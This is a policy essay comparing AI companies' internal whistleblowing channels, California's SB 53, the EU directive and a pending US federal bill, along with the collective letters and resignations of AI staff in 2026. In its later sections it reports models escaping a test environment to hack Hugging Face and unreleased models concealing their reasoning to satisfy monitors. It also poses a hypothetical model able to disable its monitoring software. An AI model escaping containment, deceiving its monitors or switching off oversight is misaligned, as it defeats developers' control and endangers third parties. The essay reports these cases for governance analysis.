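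OpenAI's safety track is more open to concerns that don't involve a broken rule. Its examples include insufficient safeguards against known risks, gaps in testing or launch processes, and new risks from a model's capabilities. An engineer who objects to the rules themselves can therefore raise the concern formally at OpenAI, but the review that follows is fairly weak. Anthropic's published procedure gives reviewers a more definite question to answer, but only if the objection concerns a breach.

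### Seven design choices

The policies can be compared on seven points that affect whether a sensible employee would use them.

| Design choice | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct, and safety concerns whether or not anyone has broken a rule | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Recipient | Compliance for safety concerns; a choice of manager, HR, Legal and others for misconduct | Responsible Scaling Officer by default, with alternatives |
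| Independence from legal and management | Compliance coordinates; its own independence is unclear | Default recipient is part of management; the board gets updates |
| Anonymity | Integrity Line, with anonymous messages in both directions | Hotline run by an outside company |
| Deadlines | Two business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns | Quarterly updates to the board |
| Appeal | None stated | A choice of recipients at the outset |
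| Published statistics | None promised | A pledge to monitor the channel, with internal and external reviews |

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with a group of legal and academic experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. In its preliminary assessment of the 2026 version, AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly met 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, so it is unclear how much AIWI influenced the result. The score also covers only the policy's text, not how OpenAI has treated actual reports.

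Much of AIWI's remaining criticism concerns independence. The 2024 policy gave the Legal team a large role, which AIWI saw as a conflict of interest because company lawyers have a duty to protect the company. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels for this reason, especially when a legal department handles the reports. OpenAI partly addressed the objection by putting Compliance in charge, but AIWI still couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.

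In the late-2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the strongest answer available, saying that the people who handle reports can start an investigation without permission, even into senior management, and can hire outside experts without approval. These answers carry some weight, since a company would be embarrassed if an employee revealed that its answer was false. But they concern how an investigation starts, and don't establish who can dismiss the head of the department or who decides what to do with the findings. At OpenAI, the investigator seeks a manager's agreement on the outcome, which seems a weak point if the manager shares the interests of the person under investigation.

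Anonymity is easier to provide, but it has limits. OpenAI says it can't access the metadata that would reveal who sent an anonymous report, and its staff can ask the sender further questions through the Integrity Line. Two-way messages matter more in a technical dispute than in a report of theft, because the reviewer will probably need to ask how the tests worked and why the new training matters. In a small team, though, each answer makes it easier to guess who the sender is.

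AIWI found another gap in the rules about identity. In its appendix for the European Union, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity without explicit consent, except where the law requires it. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it shares names only with the few people who need to know them. An engineer in San Francisco who reports by name therefore relies on Compliance to define "need to know" narrowly.

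Employees can feel exposed even when learning about a reporting channel. One respondent to AIWI's survey of people inside AI companies wrote that it was uncomfortable to ask directly about the company's procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone had taken training on internal reporting. This is one person's account of one unnamed company. If it is accurate, the notifications undermined the company's anonymous hotline before anyone used it, and the company could have fixed the problem by giving everyone the training.

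AIWI counts OpenAI's new target deadlines among the main improvements. OpenAI had said in the 2025 survey that its policy contained no specific timelines, so the targets are progress for people who report harassment or fraud. But an engineer with a safety concern still has no date to rely on, and AIWI doesn't separate the two tracks in this part of its assessment. California law also requires monthly updates to the person who reported certain catastrophic risks, and AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to providing them.

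More deadlines would not necessarily solve the engineer's problem. The most demanding standard in the Future of Life Institute's survey allows 7 days to acknowledge a report, 30 days for an update and 90 days for a final outcome. Those periods make sense for an investigation into something that has already happened, but a dispute about a release needs an answer before the release date. A company could require Compliance to answer by then, or to tell the executives in writing that a concern remains open when they make the decision. The written notice would take almost no time and would at least stop them from assuming that everyone agreed.

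OpenAI does not state a right of appeal. AIWI suggested a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee, for example, when an employee disagrees with the outcome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure includes an appeal. Unlimited appeals could favor the most persistent employees, but a company could allow only one, and only where the reviewers had overlooked evidence or failed to answer an argument. Without an appeal, an employee whose concern has produced no result can still report to an outside authority, and OpenAI says that staff are free to do this without telling the company. Since OpenAI would prefer to settle concerns internally, it has some reason to offer an appeal.

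### What outsiders can check

An employee deciding whether to trust a channel would like to know what happened to the people who used it before. In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign to get companies to publish this kind of information, with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, lawyers and academics. The campaign uses three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy and a way to make contact. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who is covered, how investigations work and how to appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence about results, such as the number of reports, how the company responded, how many people complained of retaliation and how many later left.

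AIWI argues that publishing a policy does not hurt a company competitively, because the document describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. This seems right, and companies in other industries already publish theirs, including the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

Statistics are harder to interpret than a policy. If a company with several thousand employees received no safety reports in a year, people might have had few concerns, settled them in meetings, or been too frightened to report them. AIWI warns that a low number isn't necessarily good. A high number of retaliation cases isn't necessarily bad, since a company that looks for retaliation carefully will probably find more. A company with very few reports might need to withhold details to avoid identifying someone.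 Surveys of whether staff know about the channel and trust it would help, because they include the people who decided against using it.

According to AIWI, no major AI company had reached Level 2 by December 2025. Anthropic had come closest. It had pledged to monitor how well it follows its own policy, and had informally shared some information about use of the channel during a review of the RSP with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AIWI hoped Anthropic would start publishing such figures regularly.

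Companies below Level 1 offer little to assess. A Future of Life Institute comparison from late 2025 found that Google DeepMind relied on Google's general code of conduct, which names channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. Google DeepMind told the institute that its policy was public but also mentioned several internal policies, and the institute concluded that it had no public policy. Meta's code of conduct named a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute couldn't find a public copy. xAI had said that employees were protected if they warned government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In January 2026, AIWI still listed all three companies as not having published their policies.

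xAI's survey answers suggest that publishing companies' policies would reveal real differences between them. Its policy covered violations of laws and regulations but none of the survey's other categories, so neither a breach of xAI's safety framework nor the engineer's doubt about testing would clearly qualify. Employees could report to the legal department, HR, their manager or an authority. The company allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect them.

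The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on governance and accountability. Three of the four indicators in that category concern whistleblowing: how much of the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. The fourth covers the company's structure and mission.

| Company | What it had published about its channels by January 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
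|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of the RSP | B |
| OpenAI | Full policy, including safety concerns | C |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | C- |
| Meta | Code of conduct naming an unpublished policy | D+ |
| xAI | Statement about warning government agencies | F |

These grades are only a loose guide to the channels. Seven reviewers marked each category as a whole and could weigh the indicators as they liked, so company structure may have counted for more in some reviewers' marks than in others'. OpenAI scored below Anthropic even though AIWI considered its policy more comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's policy reasonably good but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Microsoft is in neither the institute's index nor AIWI's comparison of six companies.

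The two published policies have changed little since early 2026. OpenAI's website still carried the January version of its policy in July. Anthropic's change log through the end of April shows no revision after the March version, though the framework that policy refers to has changed several times.

### Who controls the last step

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Both points affect how useful an internal channel is. Even if Compliance reviewed the engineer's concern promptly, kept the engineer's name secret and sent the Safety Advisory Group a clear summary, the executives could still go ahead with the release when the group agreed with the engineer.

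A policy also has to distinguish raising a concern from mishandling information. OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, which is reasonable for a company with valuable secrets. But the distinction may be hard to see for safety researchers who work with outside evaluators every week. In October 2026 three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. They asked for clear procedures and wrote that their sudden dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied in a statement, carried by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that it had fired them for violating clear policies on sensitive information and that it never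 dismisses anyone for raising concerns.

Critics have used the dispute to argue against relying on companies at all. Koch and two co-authors write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that a company under a voluntary regime shares only what it wants to. Koch leads AIWI, so he is not a neutral observer, and the public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the three researchers. But his broader argument doesn't depend on that case, because a company writes its own policy, employs the people who apply it and can amend it when it likes.

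Supporters of internal channels can answer that a board should be able to overrule executives, and that OpenAI's safety track ends with a committee of directors for that purpose. This is the best answer available to a company that wants to settle such disputes itself. But the policy gives the engineer no right to have the committee consider a safety concern. Compliance decides with the experts it has consulted whether the concern reaches the committee.

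## The case for legal protection when employees report outside the company

An engineer who doesn't trust Compliance to pass a concern upward could take it to someone outside the company. Supporters of this approach think better design can't fully fix a reporting channel the company controls, especially when the warning is about its leaders. They want the law to give insiders a way to reach an outside authority and to penalise companies that retaliate.

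Few advocates of legal protection want to abolish internal channels. A protected outside route may even improve those channels, since reviewers have more reason to answer properly if they know that the engineer who raised a concern can go to a state attorney general next.

Compensation for dismissal would not be enough to make the engineer in the earlier example speak. Objecting was worth 0.4 months' pay and cost 1.0, with 0.6 from the risk of dismissal and 0.4 from the risk to reputation. If a court always compensated the engineer fully for losing the job, the cost would fall to 0.4, which only equals the benefit. With a 50% chance of winning in court, the cost would be 0.7. A law therefore also has to raise the chance that the warning changes something, which depends on what the outside authority can do with the warning.

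### What the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the best-known statement of this view in June 2024, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault.

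Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with pay or shares already earned. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Finally, it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes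 had failed.

The last request is the most contentious, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to go public. That freedom would give companies a reason to build the process, but the letter contains no test for deciding when a process has failed. If independent experts studied the engineer's concern and rejected it, the company would probably say the process had worked, while the engineer might disagree.

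A company could also refuse all four principles, or adopt them and later drop them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that media coverage made OpenAI back down over its exit agreements in 2024, when the law offered little protection. They want Congress to provide that protection.

### Dangers that break no law

The signatories also objected that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's general whistleblower law, for example, protects employees in every industry who tell the government or a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law. The law protects an engineer who reports illegal dumping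 of chemical waste, but not one who reports that a model's safety tests are out of date, unless some other law requires newer tests.

New York's law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it protects contractors. Two people with the same job and the same concern can therefore have different rights in San Francisco and Manhattan.

Legislators have a reason to protect only reports of illegal conduct. A judge can compare a company's conduct with a statute, but "danger" is a matter of degree, and an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could claim to have given a warning about it. In a new field, though, legislators often write rules only after something has gone wrong, so this limit excludes earlier warnings, when they could do the most good.

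An engineer can sometimes get around this gap in legal protection by describing a safety problem as a financial one. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* mentions that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies whose disclosures involve securities fraud. An engineer at such a company could report that it falsely told investors it retests every model before release. But if the company had told investors nothing about testing, the engineer would have no fraud to report, even though the danger was the same.

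Even then, the engineer's protection can depend on whom they tell. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, said the company had fired him for reporting suspected breaches of securities law to senior management. He had not told the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, and the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, so the Court held that the Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only inside the company.

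Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but an employee has to complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, which Somers had not done, and a successful employee does not receive the doubled back pay that Dodd-Frank provides. As a result, an employee who writes to the SEC before speaking to a manager has stronger protection than one who speaks only to the manager. Companies would prefer that employees report internally first, as most recipients of SEC awards had done. The ruling concerned a single definition in Dodd-Frank and doesn't govern AI laws, but it shows why a legislature that wants to protect internal reports has to say so explicitly.

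### What California's SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect the following January. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as above the revenue threshold.

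SB 53's main protection is for "covered employees", defined as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include physical harm after someone steals a model's weights, and deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as quite narrow. LawAI finds it ambiguous. A court might include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The engineer who ran the cyberattack tests would probably qualify, but a product designer who noticed the same problem might not.

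A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law, provided the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

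The first condition depends on the size of the possible harm, not on the average number of victims. A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths (20 on average) could count if a court thought 2% was "material", while a 90% chance of 40 deaths (36 on average) could not count unless it also threatened enough injuries or damage. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new and uncertain risk meets the threshold.

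The second condition may exclude the engineer's original concern. The team had tested whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and LawAI reads the law as excluding any attack that a human directs, however large.

The engineer may do better by looking for a broken rule. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's older law protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a breach of these duties to the government. If the company's framework required new tests after the last round of training, skipping them would probably violate state law as well as company policy. The company can still reduce what counts as a violation by relaxing its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

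SB 53 also regulates the internal channel. A large developer must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report these dangers and violations anonymously. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any whom the report accuses. Directors would therefore hear about a concern even if Compliance had decided not to pass it on. But this is still closer to a mechanism for reporting concerns than for resolving them, and the company does not have to pause anything while it investigates.

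LawAI found that SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the anonymous channel than for protection from retaliation. To use the channel, an employee only has to believe in good faith that the information shows a danger or violation. To claim protection under the same section, the employee needs "reasonable cause" for that belief. An engineer could therefore report an honest but poorly supported worry, as the law invites, and have no claim under that section if a manager identified them. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies to look for the sender.

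In court, an employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps an employee whose manager has found a pretext, because companies seldom write down that they are punishing someone for a warning. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees.

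The official penalty for retaliation is small. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in about ten and a half minutes. The employee's lawsuit, in which the company may also have to pay the employee's legal fees, is probably a stronger deterrent.

### The European directive and the AI Office's reporting tool

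The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group of people, including contractors, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving relatives out, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Under the directive, people may report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority, which normally has three months to give them feedback. If nobody takes appropriate action in that time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, they can go public and keep their protection.

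The EU's whistleblower directive protects people only when they report a breach of EU law in one of the fields it covers. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act adds breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it as a breach, which would help an engineer whose company had found a loophole. People may also report a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to happen. However, a danger that no rule addresses would still fall outside the definition.

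The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can write to it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send questions back through a secure inbox. For about the first eight months, the EU Whistleblower Directive didn't protect people for reporting breaches of the AI Act through the tool. Each EU country applies the directive through its own legislation, so an engineer employed in San Francisco can't count on its protection, even though the AI Office may read the engineer's report.

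### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, US Senate bill S.1792, deals most directly with dangers that involve no breach of the law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect people who report an AI-related breach of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no threshold of 50 victims and doesn't list the ways in which the harm must happen.

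The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. It would also protect those who report to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to act, so it would cover someone who, like Somers, had reported only internally. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would have to prove only that they had acted in good faith, not that anyone had broken the law. The bill's standard is slightly stricter, because it depends on what the person "reasonably believes".

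The bill protects reports that a company failed to respond to a danger, so it might not cover the first report of that danger. If the engineer is the first to notice and report a danger, and a manager retaliates that afternoon, the company could argue that it had only just learned of the danger and had not yet failed to respond. A court might well reject this argument, but Congress could prevent it by protecting reports of the danger itself.

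Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful employee would get the job back, with double back pay, interest and compensation that includes legal fees. Doubling the back pay helps offset the risk of losing the case. An employee who loses 12 months' pay and has a 50% chance of recovering 24 months' pay breaks even on average, but would expect to lose 6 months' pay if back pay were not doubled. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The Office of Senator Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, blames restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging disclosures to the government (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

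The bill has support but has made little progress. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in favour of it to the chairman of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, which has jurisdiction. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending on 5 November. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

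The bill's sponsors could reintroduce it, and the idea has supporters in both parties. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new majority as eager to investigate AI companies but undecided on what form its AI policy will take.

### A lawful deployment that an employee thinks is dangerous

Suppose the engineer's company is using its new model for its own research and has no plans to release it. The model has permission to change code on the company's computers, and the engineer thinks it could switch off the software that monitors it. The company has followed its framework, made every filing the law requires, and judged the risk acceptable.

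| | SB 53 | EU directive with the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force | Pending bill |
| People protected | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only covered employees | Employees, contractors, applicants, relatives and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Lawful dangers | Catastrophic risks only | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of a rule | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
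| Outside recipients | State Attorney General and federal authorities | National and EU authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

SB 53 gives the engineer a reasonable chance of protection. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own use of a model, and a model evading its developer's control is one of the three listed ways of causing harm. The engineer would have to explain how the loss of control could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that it could, the company may not punish the engineer for reporting it to the Attorney General. A contractor who tested the same model would not be protected unless a court treated the contractor as an employee.

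In Europe the engineer has a weaker case. Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. A recital in the Act suggests that a model used only for internal processes doesn't count as on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Recitals aren't binding, but they help courts interpret the Act. The engineer could argue that research on the company's next product is essential to that product. Until a court or the AI Office settles the point, the engineer would have to guess whether there was an infringement to report.

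The federal bill, which Congress hasn't passed, fits this case best because it mentions the "use" of AI and doesn't require that a law was broken. The company and the engineer would still disagree about whether the response to the danger was appropriate, but to keep the job, the engineer would only have to show that the belief was reasonable.

### Secrets, patchworks and officials who can't judge the claim

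Companies object that a right to report would let employees give away secrets. The usual reply is that all these laws direct reports mainly to officials. California exempts employee reports from its public records law, and officials who pass them on must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Federal trade secrets law already gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, so it may not help an engineer who is worried about a lawful deployment. The federal bill protects only "lawful" disclosures, and a company could argue that revealing a trade secret without that immunity was not lawful, a gap Congress could close by adding one sentence.

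Security leaks are a more serious worry. A convincing report might explain how to get around a model's safeguards, which a foreign government would want to know. An engineer can usually describe a danger without attaching the model's weights or a working attack, but the office that receives the report also has to keep it secure. LawAI notes that SB 53 sets no confidentiality requirements for reports to the Attorney General. But employees can also reveal weak security that a company may prefer not to publicise, and the federal bill would protect people who report lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

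The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for whistleblower protections than for other AI rules. A company might need to change a product to satisfy different states, but it can refrain from retaliating in every state without much difficulty. The patchwork is a problem for employees, because their rights depend on where they work, and a federal law would solve it.

Congress could also remove state protections before it passes federal ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft federal package that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. According to the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her co-author, Jay Obernolte, also sponsors the House version of the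 *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If the override passed and the whistleblower bill didn't, engineers in California might lose protection they now have.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials may not understand the warning or have the power to act on it. LawAI concedes much of this. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to compel a company to change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 therefore makes it safer for the engineer to speak but may hardly raise the chance of a different decision.

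Supporters can reply that an official doesn't need to settle the technical question alone. Large developers must already send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An official could compare the engineer's report with the latest summary and ask the company about any difference. LawAI wants both state offices to gain access to specialist expertise. The "Right to Warn" signatories had a similar need in mind when they asked for access to an independent organisation as well as to regulators. These steps would take time, so they would help more with a model that the company expects to use for a year than with one due for release next week.

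Legislators can also reduce the number of weak reports by choosing carefully whom they protect. After vetoing an earlier bill, California's governor convened an expert group on frontier AI (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, set out options for whistleblower law. Legislators could protect contractors as well as employees, and could protect good-faith reports of risks that break no law, following the model of cybersecurity.

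SB 53 left out contractors, and it protected reports of dangers that break no law only when they came from "covered employees", the people responsible for those risks. LawAI sees an advantage in the second restriction because these employees are best placed to judge the risks. But LawAI also says that AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so officials who lack expertise would want to hear from them too. A rule based on the work people do, whatever their contract, would protect these contractors without inviting reports from everyone in the company.

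Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly protects an engineer who tells the public. If the Attorney General reads a California engineer's report and does nothing, the engineer would then speak to a journalist without the protection of either.

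## The case for collective statements and public resignation

When an engineer goes to a journalist alone, the company can easily dismiss the warning by replying that one employee doesn't have the full picture. If the engineer resigns in protest, the company can hire a replacement. Supporters of collective statements want employees to act together, because managers can't plausibly call a doubt eccentric when hundreds of their staff have put their names to it. Supporters of public resignation want people who leave to say why, which shows colleagues and governments that a well-informed person thought the matter serious enough to give up a job over.

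Both methods also suit concerns about the whole industry, which no company's internal channel can settle. An engineer may think that the industry is moving too fast and that a company which slowed down alone would only fall behind. Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer nor OpenAI's Compliance team can do anything about the other company's next training run. Much of the public dissent by AI staff in 2026 was of this kind.

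### From the February resignations to a joint letter

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that in the week before 16 February 2026, some of the researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs and warned of risks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, several researchers had already resigned in public over the previous few years, though most of the criticism had concerned OpenAI.

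In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident alarmed people who worked on similar systems. Nine people told the New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the industry was building AI too fast.

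About a week after the disclosure, on 28 July, staff at these and other companies published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it. The signatories argued that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

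A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Among them were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Gold reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment.

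### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic signatories, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on social media that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful. He said in an interview that the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents had increased his concern, but that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing".

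His posts attracted more than 100 million views, according to Mint. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called this a good thing. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar conversations in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

Some current employees of the companies then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said he was speaking personally and that more senior employees were more concerned. Julie Steele of OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter.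 Coxon's resignation probably didn't change their minds, but their public statements now went much further than the letter.

Two days after Coxon's posts, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as a small side project. It aimed to win stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people considering resignation should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The July signatories had asked the government for help, but the coalition wanted to pressure employers, and to keep doing so after news coverage faded.

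OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made its staff more cautious. Korbak and colleagues say that one of the three, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the letter. But *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that all three warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees. That effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's true reason for the dismissals, because staff only need to be unsure where the limits are.

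### The November report on unreleased models

On 24 November, the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their most advanced internal models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations that seemed designed to satisfy human monitors. The sources described tests in which the models had been difficult or even impossible to control.

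Some staff thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several feared executives would put profit before safety and had become "out of touch" with the risks.

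OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. In these accounts, neither company denied that its employees had such doubts. Anthropic's concession about internal models matters to a worried engineer because a decision not to release a model leaves the risks of internal deployment in place.

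### How private doubts become common knowledge

Supporters often say that public statements create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Creating common knowledge goes further than ending pluralistic ignorance.

Suppose that 100 engineers all doubt a release, and that each would object openly if they were sure at least 20 others would join in. If they know nothing about each other's views, nobody objects. If someone privately tells each engineer that the doubt is widespread, each still has to guess whether the others have heard the same thing and will act on it. A published list of names removes the guesswork, because everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can too.

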